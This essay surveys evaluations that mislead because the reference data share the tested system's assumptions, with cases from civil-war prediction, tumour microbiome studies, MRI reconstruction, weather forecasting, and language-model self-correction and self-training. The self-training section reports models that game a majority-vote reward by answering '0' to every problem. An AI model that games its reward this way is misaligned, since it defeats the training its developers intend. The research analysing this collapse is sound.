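Kapoor and Narayanan did this for studies that predict civil wars from facts such as a country's income and form of government. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to study civil wars, mainly to explain past ones. More recently, several papers had reported that flexible machine-learning models predict wars far better.

They searched for papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 and found 124. They kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks, and these were the same four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models. The four were by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019). This is a different Kaufman from the one who helped to define leakage. All four papers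 appeared in top-ten journals in the field.

The table shows the scores before and after correction, with AUC on a 100-point scale. The complex model is a random forest in the papers by Muchlinski and by Colaresi and Mahmood. In the other two papers, it is AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Where a paper tested several logistic regressions, the table shows the one that did best after correction.

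| Study | Measure | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 94 | 64 | 83 | 68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 91 | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| Wang | AUC | 94 | 82 | 80 | 81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

The advantage of the complex models disappears or nearly disappears. The remaining differences of a few points may mean little, since there are few wars to test on. In another of the 12 papers, whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, an AUC of 85 had a 95% confidence interval from 66 to 95.

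The largest fall came from the way Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing data. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values at all. They filled the gaps by running a program on the training and test data together, which estimated each missing value from the rest of the case's data. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in their appendix that this data included the outcome, whether a war had begun. The program learned from the training data how each variable tends to differ between war and peace, then filled in values for each test case that fit its outcome. The random forest then recovered the outcomes from those values.

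The random forest relied most on the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original training data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all, and those for peace clustered in a narrow band that reappeared in the test data. A random forest can learn that a value inside a band means peace, while logistic regression can learn only that higher values make war more or less likely, so it gained less from the same leak.

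Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a small simulation. They generated 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace, with a single feature that averaged one standard deviation higher in the war cases. With the complete data, no classifier could be right more than about 69% of the time. They deleted some of the values and filled them in with the faulty method. Measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, even though the data contained less real information.

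Sharma found that filling in missing values from the whole dataset makes almost no difference, but Sharma's procedure did not use the outcomes, and the gaps were far smaller than those Muchlinski and colleagues had to fill. Both studies would appear in the survey under joint pre-processing, which is a reason to ask what information a step uses before judging how serious it is.

The fault also spread to other studies that reused the data. Colaresi and Mahmood, and then Wang, used the training dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in, and tested their own models on parts of it. Wang's paper was a published criticism of the 2016 study, but neither it nor a second critique identified the problem, which remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply.

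The study by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had a different leak. Its features included other researchers' codings of the same wars and a variable for a war's duration, which had a value only if there had been a war. The study also predicted whether a war was going on rather than whether one would begin. It compared its models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that predicting whatever happened the year before is a better simple rule. It is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

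The corrections also have limits. For the 2016 study, Kapoor and Narayanan had to use a different program to fill in the missing values, so the fall from 94 to 64 may come from the new program as well as from removing the leak. They also say that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for any estimate. For the two studies that reused the data, they kept the original program but ran it on the training and test data separately. That program cannot run without the outcomes, so some information about them may remain in the corrected test data, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe these scores as a possible upper bound.

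### Microbes in tumours

A similar fault affected a much more prominent study, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), which Poore, Knight and colleagues published in *Nature*. It reported that different cancers contain distinct mixtures of microbes. The team looked for non-human sequences in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic sequences from patients' tumours, normal tissue and blood. They then trained models to recognise each type of cancer from the microbes. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate, and some needed only a blood sample. The work was also central to founding a company, Micronoma.

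Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, downloaded the data and found two major errors. One was in the counts of bacterial reads. Sequencing machines produce short stretches of DNA called reads, and a program assigns each read to a species by comparing it with a database of known genomes. Poore and colleagues had removed the reads that matched a human reference genome, but more than a million human reads remained in a typical sample. Their database contained no human genome, and many of its draft bacterial genomes included stretches of human DNA mislabeled as bacterial. The program therefore counted human reads as bacterial.

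The 2020 study found an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads in 156 bladder samples, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36. To confirm the cause, they compared the reads from one tumour with a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes. The program assigned more than 1.4 million pairs of reads to the bacterium, but 98% of those reads matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of pairs assigned to *Streptococcus* fell to 10,792.

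Wrong counts don't necessarily help a classifier, since errors unrelated to the type of cancer would only add noise. The near-perfect accuracy came from the other error, which arose during normalisation. Before training any model, Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to remove differences caused by laboratories' equipment and methods. This adjustment gave samples different values depending on their type of cancer, even where the original counts were all the same.

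The clearest example of this is *Hepandensovirus*. Steven Salzberg, who led the re-analysis, said in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) that it is a shrimp virus and does not exist in humans. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. All 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had a count of zero. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low or lower. A rule that flagged every sample at or below this value would find 90% of these cancers and wrongly flag about 0.4% of the other samples. The virus was the most important feature for recognising this cancer in the version of the data from which the team had most strictly removed contamination.

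The same happened with models that distinguished tumours from healthy tissue. For one kind of kidney cancer, the top feature was a bacterium, *Thiorhodospira*. It had no reads in 85 of the 92 samples and a single read in each of the other seven (four tumour and three normal). After normalisation, its values in tumours and in normal tissue barely overlapped.

Since the original counts were nearly identical, the difference must have come from other information that the adjustment used. As with the patient IDs in the breast-cancer contest, holding out samples could not expose this. It is less clear exactly what went wrong in the adjustment. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, Aaron Thomason blamed 58 genomes with too few reads, including *Hepandensovirus*, which the team's code had marked for removal but had stayed in the data and could have distorted the calculation.

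In February 2024, Knight's group defended the work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They reported that the microbial signatures persisted under updated methods, and said that a study of an independent, carefully decontaminated set of samples had already supported their conclusions about cancer types. The editors of *Nature* had experts review both the criticism and the response, then retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 because some findings no longer supported its conclusions. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Knight still maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

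By then the paper had 610 citations, and other groups had built on its data, as Wang had with the civil war data. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024) reports that at least a dozen studies reused the faulty numbers. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one such study, which had predicted patients' prognosis and response to drugs, after they re-analysed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce their results.

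Later work has tested how much of the original idea holds up. The 2024 recount covered 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and found that the earlier numbers were often more than 1,000 times too high. When the study appeared in a journal, Salzberg said in ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* that the team had found no association with microbes for many types of cancer. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026) also found many widely reported links statistically unreliable, but some passed its tests. One involved *Streptococcus anginosus*. In laboratory experiments, this bacterium made oral cancer cells grow faster and spread, which is evidence for the link that does not depend on the disputed counts.

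## Reference data built with the system's own assumptions: medical images and weather forecasts

In the studies of civil wars and tumour microbes, information about the answers leaked into the models' input data. A test can also mislead without such a leak if the people who made the reference data used the same methods or assumptions as the system being tested. Applied mathematicians have called one version of this the "inverse crime" since 1992, when David Colton and Rainer Kress warned against it in a textbook on wave scattering.

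### The inverse crime

Solving an inverse problem means working backwards from measurements to their cause, such as finding an object's shape from the sound waves that bounce off it. The usual approach uses a forward model, which calculates the measurements a given object would produce. A program then searches for the object whose calculated measurements match the real ones.

Researchers often test such a program on simulated measurements of an invented object, because they know the right answer. They commit the inverse crime if they simulate the measurements with the same forward model that the program uses to interpret them. Every forward model simplifies the physics, and using the same one for both steps makes the resulting errors cancel. Colton and Kress therefore wanted the test data to come from a solver with "no connection to the inverse solver", a phrase from their book that Wirgin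 quotes in *The inverse crime*.

A simple example adapted from Wirgin shows how the errors cancel. Suppose a quantity p produces the measurement p + 0.2p², but the program's model leaves out the second term. If p is 0.5, a real instrument reads 0.55, and the program reports that p is 0.55, which is 10% too high. If the tester instead simulates the reading with the program's model, the reading is 0.5 and the program reports exactly 0.5. The test would show no error even if the missing term were ten times larger.

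Wirgin nevertheless defends the inverse crime as a way to find faults. In one example, a calculation is used to locate a flat mirror from a wave it reflects. When the data come from the calculation's own model, it returns the correct position along with infinitely many wrong ones, spaced half a wavelength apart. This shows that one frequency is not enough to determine the position, and that adding a second would be. The test can therefore expose a fault in a method, but passing it is little evidence that the method works on real measurements.

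*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that map the inside of the body from electrical measurements, also treats the test as a basic check on a program. For the next stage, it recommends simulating the data with an independent model, or at least with a much finer and differently arranged grid. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which presents an AI method for inverse problems, includes a check of the weaker kind. Its test measurements came from less accurate numerical solvers than its training data and differed from that data by up to 10%. Because the solvers differed only in accuracy and shared the same equations, this check could not reveal a mistake in the physics.

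### Medical images that someone had already processed

An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies on a grid called k-space, with coarse shapes near the centre and fine detail towards the edges. A Fourier transform turns these measurements into a picture. A full set of measurements takes a long time to collect, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from a fraction of them. To test an algorithm, they take a complete scan, discard most of the measurements, run the algorithm on the rest and compare the result with the image from the complete scan.

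The test requires raw measurements, which few public databases contain. Many more offer finished images, meant for tasks such as outlining organs. Researchers often download these images and apply the Fourier transform to produce what look like raw measurements. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, showed that this makes algorithms look better than they are, because scanners and databases have already processed the images in ways users may not know about.

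One hidden step is zero-padding, which many commercial scanners use to enlarge an image by surrounding the measured part of k-space with zeros. The scanner then combines the signals from its several receivers, which also replaces the zeros with artificial values. Anyone who later converts the image back to k-space finds a grid that looks fully measured, although the real data all lie in the middle. Tests usually keep more points near the centre than near the edges, so they keep a larger share of the real data than the researchers realise. In one demonstration, the test nominally kept 17% of the grid points, equivalent to a scan six times faster than normal. With the twofold padding that scanners often apply by default, it kept 24% or 38% of the real data, depending on how strongly it favoured the centre, so the true speed-up was only 4.1 or 2.6 times.

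The other hidden step is JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding detail. The reference image and the reconstruction both come from the compressed image, so both lack the same detail, and comparing them cannot reveal the loss. This shared error is the shared term in the squared-error decomposition. Compression also leaves less detail to reconstruct, which makes the task easier than it would be with a hospital's raw measurements.

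Shimron and colleagues processed raw knee scans in controlled ways to measure both effects. They tested compressed sensing, which looks for an image with a compact mathematical description; dictionary learning, which assembles the image from small patterns learned from the same scan; and a deep neural network trained on other scans. They tuned each algorithm separately for each version of the data. The table shows how much the measured error fell because of the processing alone. The ranges cover different ways of choosing which measurements to keep.

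| Algorithm | Fall in error with twofold zero-padding | Fall in error with heavy JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 26–34% | 39–67% |
| Dictionary learning | 37–42% | 15–36% |
| Neural network | 38–41% | 36–44% |

The measured error kept falling as heavier compression made the images visibly worse. In one example at JPEG's default quality, the network's error was 30% lower than without compression, though the reconstructions looked much the same.

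The team also gave networks trained on processed images unprocessed data, as a hospital would. One network's performance dropped by 47% after training on padded images, and its pictures of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, were blurred and missing some fine details. Some of that drop may come from the mismatch between training and test data rather than from an inflated score on the padded images.

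Processed data can mislead even when they are used only to compare algorithms, because they help some algorithms more than others. When Shimron and colleagues kept half of the measurements, the network's error on uncompressed images was 30% lower than that of compressed sensing, but after heavy compression, compressed sensing had the lower error. Researchers often defend such comparisons by saying that every algorithm gets the same help, and Shimron and colleagues accept that the comparisons are sometimes useful. Their results are a stronger reason for doubt than the objection they raise, which is that papers also report absolute figures, such as the speed-up of a scan, and so make careful researchers who use raw data look uncompetitive.

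Shimron and colleagues noticed such uses of data becoming more common in the papers they reviewed, but they did not count how many published studies have this problem. Even a database of k-space data can have a similar flaw. *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025) studies datasets in which an algorithm has estimated part of k-space. Testing another algorithm on these data partly measures how well it matches the first algorithm's estimates.

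### Weather forecasts checked against their own analyses

Meteorologists have a better reason for using a processed reference, because no complete record of the atmosphere exists. To start a forecast, a weather centre needs to know the temperature, wind and humidity everywhere, including over oceans with few instruments. It therefore takes its model's previous short forecast and corrects it with new observations. The result, called an analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at that moment. Centres commonly use their later analyses to check their earlier forecasts.

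Suppose a six-hour forecast for a patch of ocean is 2 degrees too warm. If the analysis gives equal weight to this forecast and to an accurate buoy, it will be 1 degree too warm, and the forecast will appear only 1 degree too warm compared with it. If there is no buoy, the analysis repeats the forecast and the measured error is zero. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020), in *“Twin-analysis” verification*, point out that a centre that used no observations at all would get a perfect score. For the same reason, adding observations in a poorly observed region can make forecasts appear worse, because it pulls the analysis away from the model's errors.

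The effect of this shared origin fades as the forecast extends further ahead. A bias in the model can last longer, because the same model produces the forecast and contributes to every analysis.

To find the true error, researchers need an atmosphere they know completely. Privé and Errico (2015), in *Spectral analysis of forecast error investigated with an observing system simulation experiment*, used a 13-month run of one weather model as the "true" weather. They simulated observations of it at the times and places of real observations from 2011, and included realistic errors. They then used these observations in a different model, from NASA, to make analyses and daily forecasts for two simulated months.

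Checking the forecasts against NASA's own analyses significantly understated their errors for up to 48 hours. The understatement was largest for humidity in the lower atmosphere, where the apparent squared error after 24 hours was 25–50% of the true one. For temperature at the height with about half the atmosphere's mass below it, the large-scale error was also too low at 24 hours but nearly right by 48. The check overstated small-scale temperature errors, however, because the analyses varied more at those scales than the simulated truth did.

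To study part of the effect in the real atmosphere, Hotta and colleagues ran the same forecasting system twice at the Japan Meteorological Agency, using the same observations but different starting states. They then scored forecasts from one run against analyses from the other. This way the forecasts and analyses share much less history, but any bias in the model still affects both. The measured errors were larger than in the usual check for at least a day, and for three days or more for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere. For one standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern, the difference after 24 hours was about as large as the effect of adding or removing a satellite instrument. A centre that relied on short-range scores from the usual check could therefore easily misjudge an upgrade.

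For longer forecasts, the problem can be small. *Skill of Long-Range Forecasts of Ocean Wave Spectra from the Navy ESPC* (2025) compares US Navy wave forecasts 3 and 17 days ahead with the Navy's own analyses and with satellite measurements. The two checks largely agree, although the forecasts consistently correlate more strongly with the analyses.

The main argument for using analyses is coverage. Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, warn that checks against observations can miss the oceans, where conventional instruments are few. Observations also have errors, which *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) notes can be much larger than those of an analysis. These are good reasons to keep using analyses, but the argument from coverage is weakest where observations are scarce, because an analysis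 there consists mostly of the model's own forecast. Hotta and colleagues found that the false optimism lasted longest in such places.

Checking a forecast against another centre's analysis reduces the assumptions the two share, but that analysis can also be wrong. *Estimating analysis error statistics using the TIGGE database* (Hamill, 2013) compared a year of analyses from five centres and found very large random and systematic differences for many common quantities.

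### AI weather models trained on reanalysis

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a series of analyses that a single system produces for decades of past weather. They usually use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A model that learns to reproduce ERA5 also learns its biases, so checking the model against ERA5 is similar to checking a traditional forecast against its own analysis, as *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) observed. As with other shared errors, holding out some years of data does not solve the problem.

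The practice is still common, and sometimes it does little harm. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) starts all its forecasts from ERA5 and scores them against ERA5, but it compares each model with a lower-precision copy that has learned the same biases.

Comparisons between AI and physics-based models are more exposed to this problem. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that scoring AI models against their training data could be unfair. They repeated their comparison with the analyses ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts, and the results were broadly the same. This is reassuring, but the check is only partly independent because those analyses come from a newer version of the system behind ERA5.

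The choice of reference data can change which system scores best at forecasting record heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 2022. They first scored the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analyses. This followed the usual convention of scoring models against the analyses they trained on or started from, so that systematic differences between analyses do not penalise them. In forecasts made three days ahead, the squared error of the AI systems' probabilities for record heat was 24% and 21% lower than that of the physics-based forecasts.

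Against ERA5, the physics-based forecasts were better at that same range, while the AI systems were better at some others. By contrast, an earlier AI model trained on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based forecasts when ERA5 was the reference, but did worst of all against the operational analyses. The two references differ greatly on what happened. ERA5 contains 622,799 local heat records for the year and the operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both.

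Wessel and colleagues then tested the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. Neither AI system had trained directly on these readings, although both sets of analyses had used them. The AI systems still did better three days ahead, but by smaller margins of 10% and 7%. These margins don't directly measure how much the first comparison overstated the AI systems' advantage, because stations cover only some places and the team defined records by each station's own history. They are still stronger evidence than the larger margins that the AI systems were better.

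AI systems have also begun to produce the analyses themselves, which creates a further problem. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents one that estimates the state of the atmosphere directly from observations. When its analyses replaced ERA5 as the reference, humidity forecasts from every system tested appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time, so a three-day forecast could look as accurate as a two-day one. The forecasts looked better because the AI's analyses were smoother than ERA5 and contained less small-scale variation for a forecast to get wrong. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts gained too, so the cause was not an error that one system shared with the reference. The gain disappeared for large-scale pressure patterns, which depend less on small-scale detail.

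The World Meteorological Organization's standard for physics-based models is to score each system against its own analysis. When Gupta and colleagues used this method, forecasts started from their AI's analyses appeared up to about 20% better than those started from ERA5 for some high-altitude temperatures and humidities. The same forecasts were worse when scored against ERA5. The team recommends scoring all systems against one fixed reference that no AI produced, such as ERA5 or observations.

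Some weather services already check their AI models against observations. Germany's weather service trained AICON on a reanalysis from its own physics-based model and has used AICON in daily operations since March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that the AI model is competitive with the physics-based one in routine checks against observations, particularly near the ground and in the short to medium range.

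*Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) reports that ERA5 matches satellite-based rainfall measurements poorly in the tropics, and that three AI models trained on ERA5 also perform poorly there. Testing the models against ERA5 would have missed any errors they had learned from it.

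## A language model that checks its own answers

A weather analysis repeats some of the forecast's errors, but it also contains new observations. A language model that rereads its own answer to look for mistakes may have no new information, because the review draws on the same training as the answer. Several research groups nevertheless reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-ran some of the methods and found that the gains came from something other than self-correction.

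### Revising with and without the correct answers

In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again using the review. Two of the earlier studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The experimenters kept the model's current answer if it was right and asked for another revision if it was wrong.

Huang and colleagues tried the procedure with and without the correct answers, using two OpenAI models and up to two rounds of revision. The questions came from GSM8K, which contains school maths problems; CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, which contains questions that require combining several facts.

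| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with correct answers | Revised twice, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 scores come from 100 or 200 questions per test, so differences of a few points may be chance. But every gain disappeared without the correct answers. Using those answers is clearly leakage, because anyone who already had them would not need the model.

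Guessing would have produced similar gains. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that swapped each wrong answer for a random untried option would fix a quarter of its errors in the first round and half by the end of the second. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% without any review, close to the 89.7% it reached. GPT-4 would have reached 91%, well above its actual 85.5%.

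A little algebra shows why the correct answers matter so much. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the fraction of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the fraction of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in score = (1 − a) × r − a × s

Let a be the model's initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and s the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. If revision stops once the answer is correct, s is zero and the score can't fall. Without that stopping rule, revision raises the score only if r is more than a/(1 − a) times as large as s. The required ratio rises with initial accuracy, and on GSM8K it is about 3 for GPT-3.5 and about 21 for GPT-4.

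When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers, it did not reliably distinguish right ones from wrong ones. It kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Its score on CommonSenseQA probably collapsed because many wrong options look relevant to the question, and a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised either model's score.

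Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to the instructions. In a constrained writing task, an earlier study's feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than its first prompt, and revision appeared to raise the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

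These models are now several generations old. More recent work, such as *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), still finds self-correction unreliable, at least in smaller models.

It covers small models, including some trained to reason at length, and finds that their accuracy tends to fall as they reason longer while correcting themselves. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-feedback as brittle and mostly suited to large models that already reason well. *AhaPro* (November 2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, still called self-correction without outside feedback unreliable, although it cited the 2023 results as its evidence. *AhaPro* also cites a finding that models correct their reasoning better when someone shows them where the error is, which suggests that finding mistakes is a large part of the difficulty. These findings don't settle how well the strongest current models review their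 own work.

One precaution is to tell the model to keep its original reasoning if its review finds no errors, as the prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) does. This protects right answers only if the model doesn't report errors that aren't there.

### Programs that pass their author's tests

Code looks like a better candidate for self-checking because a computer can run it, though running a program shows only what it does. Checking whether that is correct requires tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program would give. If nobody has supplied tests, a model can write its own from the task description, run its program on them, and revise the program when a test fails.

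Suppose the task is to count the days in a hotel booking, including both the first and the last. A model that overlooks the instruction to include both may write a program that returns 2 for a booking from 3 to 5 March, and a test that expects 2. The program passes, although the correct answer is 3. The test would expose the mistake if the model made it only in the program. If only the test is wrong, a correct program fails, and the model may change the program to give the wrong answer.

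When a test's expected outputs come from running the program itself, the test repeats any mistakes in the program, so the program passes even if it is wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls this a "circularity of error", and it closely resembles the inverse crime. These tests can show that a later edit has changed the program's behaviour, but not that the original behaviour was correct.

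Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured the accuracy of tests that models write from the problem description alone. They asked four models for ten tests per problem on two sets of basic Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Depending on the model and the task set, 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were right, but every expected output was right for only 44% to 59% of the problems.

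The next table shows what happened when the models revised their programs twice using details of the failed tests. The scores are for HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests for grading.

| Model | First program | Revised using correct tests | Revised using its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
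| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

Most of the harm came from false alarms. Claude's tests included at least one wrong expected output on 43% of the HumanEval problems, while its first program was wrong on only 11%. So on at least 32% of the problems, a correct program was bound to fail an incorrect test. Even if the tests had caught every real bug, there would have been about three false alarms for each bug caught.

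The wrong outputs also cluster in certain problems. Claude's outputs were right 89% of the time. If the errors were spread at random, Claude would have produced ten right outputs in a row for only 32% of problems, but it did so for 57%. Misread tasks would cause such clustering, since one misreading can spoil several tests at once. It could also arise because some problems have outputs that are harder to work out.

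When Claude was told only that its program had failed, without the test's expected output, its score fell to 86.6% instead of 79.3%, presumably because it no longer had a wrong output to match.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder problems from programming competitions, this limited feedback raised GPT-4o's score from 46.0% to 49.1%. More of the first programs were wrong on these problems, so a failed test was more likely to mean the program had a real bug. The other three models did not gain overall, and Claude's score fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when the feedback included details of its failed tests.

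False alarms at least show up as failures. Unearned success comes from wrong programs that pass, because the model then stops revising and presents them as finished.

### Training on the majority answer

A model can also supply the reference answers for its own training. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a model attempts each problem many times, a program rewards the attempts whose final answer is correct, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common answer. Their model attempted each problem 32 times, and every attempt that agreed with the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

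This worked well at first. On three held-out sets of competition problems, the model at its best gave about twice as many correct answers as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. The gains were real improvements in accuracy rather than an artefact of the reward, because the held-out problems were scored against answers that did not come from the model.

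Suppose a model's single attempts are right 40% of the time on average, but its most common answer is right on 60% of the problems. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, while its reward rises to 100% because every attempt now agrees with the others. On the remaining 40% of problems, training has removed whatever right answers the model used to give. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, in general, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

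Worse, a model can earn full reward by answering "0" to every problem, because the majority answer is then always "0" and every attempt matches it. On the third training set, which held 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. By that point the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained this way that reasoned correctly through a problem and then entered "0" as its answer.

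Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers; one percent of the training set, about 174 problems, was enough. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority answer is more likely to be right. The third was to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. This made training much more stable without much loss of performance, because the answers used for checking no longer changed with the model. A model that answered "0" to everything would earn a reward only on problems whose fixed answer was 0. But the fixed answers still include the original model's mistakes, and training still rewards the model for repeating them.

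All of these experiments used the same specialist maths model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several models and found that all but one failed during long training. The exception was another maths model, trained on maths problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can guide training much as correct answers do, but says it is still unsettled when training without labels works. It also notes that gains can come from contamination or from rewards unrelated to correctness, so the early improvements warrant some caution.

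### The driver and the fuel gauge

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of self-validation since 2000, when Jonathan Vogel described a driver named Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works, but she has no reason to think that it does or that it doesn't. Each day she looks at it and reasons as follows, in the version given by Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*:

1. The gauge reads "full".
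2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge's reading matches the tank.
4. After many such days, the gauge has matched the tank every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne never looks in the tank. She gets the second step from the gauge, so she would reach the third no matter what the gauge read. Almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge's reliability, but identifying the faulty step is surprisingly hard.

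Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's first step is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and her second because the gauge is in fact reliable. The rest is ordinary deduction and induction, so her conclusion seems justified under reliabilism.

Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. James Van Cleve has argued that responding by requiring such a reason first leads to widespread scepticism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains. People would need a reason to trust their eyes before they could learn anything by looking, and it is hard to say where they could get one.

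The induction doesn't explain the problem either. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum (2010) imagines that Roxanne knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then deduce from a single "match" that it is always right.

Titelbaum's own diagnosis is that Roxanne is conducting a "no-lose investigation". An inquiry into a claim is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

- At the start, the inquirer has no justification for the claim.
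- The inquirer knows that the inquiry will not provide justification for rejecting it.
- The inquirer knows that if the claim is true, the inquiry will provide justification for accepting it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester's stories happen to be true. It would still be absurd for the king to treat them as confirmation, since he would have heard similar stories even if the rumour were false.

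Vogel had considered a diagnosis like this and doubted it, because people can reliably tell that they are conscious, even though that check can't come out negative either. Titelbaum replies that the first condition rules this case out, because anyone able to inquire starts with justification for believing that they are conscious.

Roxanne is certain to record a match whether the gauge works or is broken. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false does not change the claim's probability. *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor, 2026) recommends that reliabilists use Bayesian tools for this problem.

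Another reply accepts reliabilism and uses it to reject Roxanne's conclusion. Hilary Kornblith argued that she is really checking an instrument against its own readings, a process that is unreliable because it would approve a broken gauge as readily as a working one. Briesen defends a reply of this kind, which has to explain how a series of reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. For that explanation Briesen relies on Jonathan Weisberg, who locates the fault in the induction. Roxanne generalises about the gauge using beliefs about the tank that came from the gauge, and these make her conclusion look better supported than the readings alone would.

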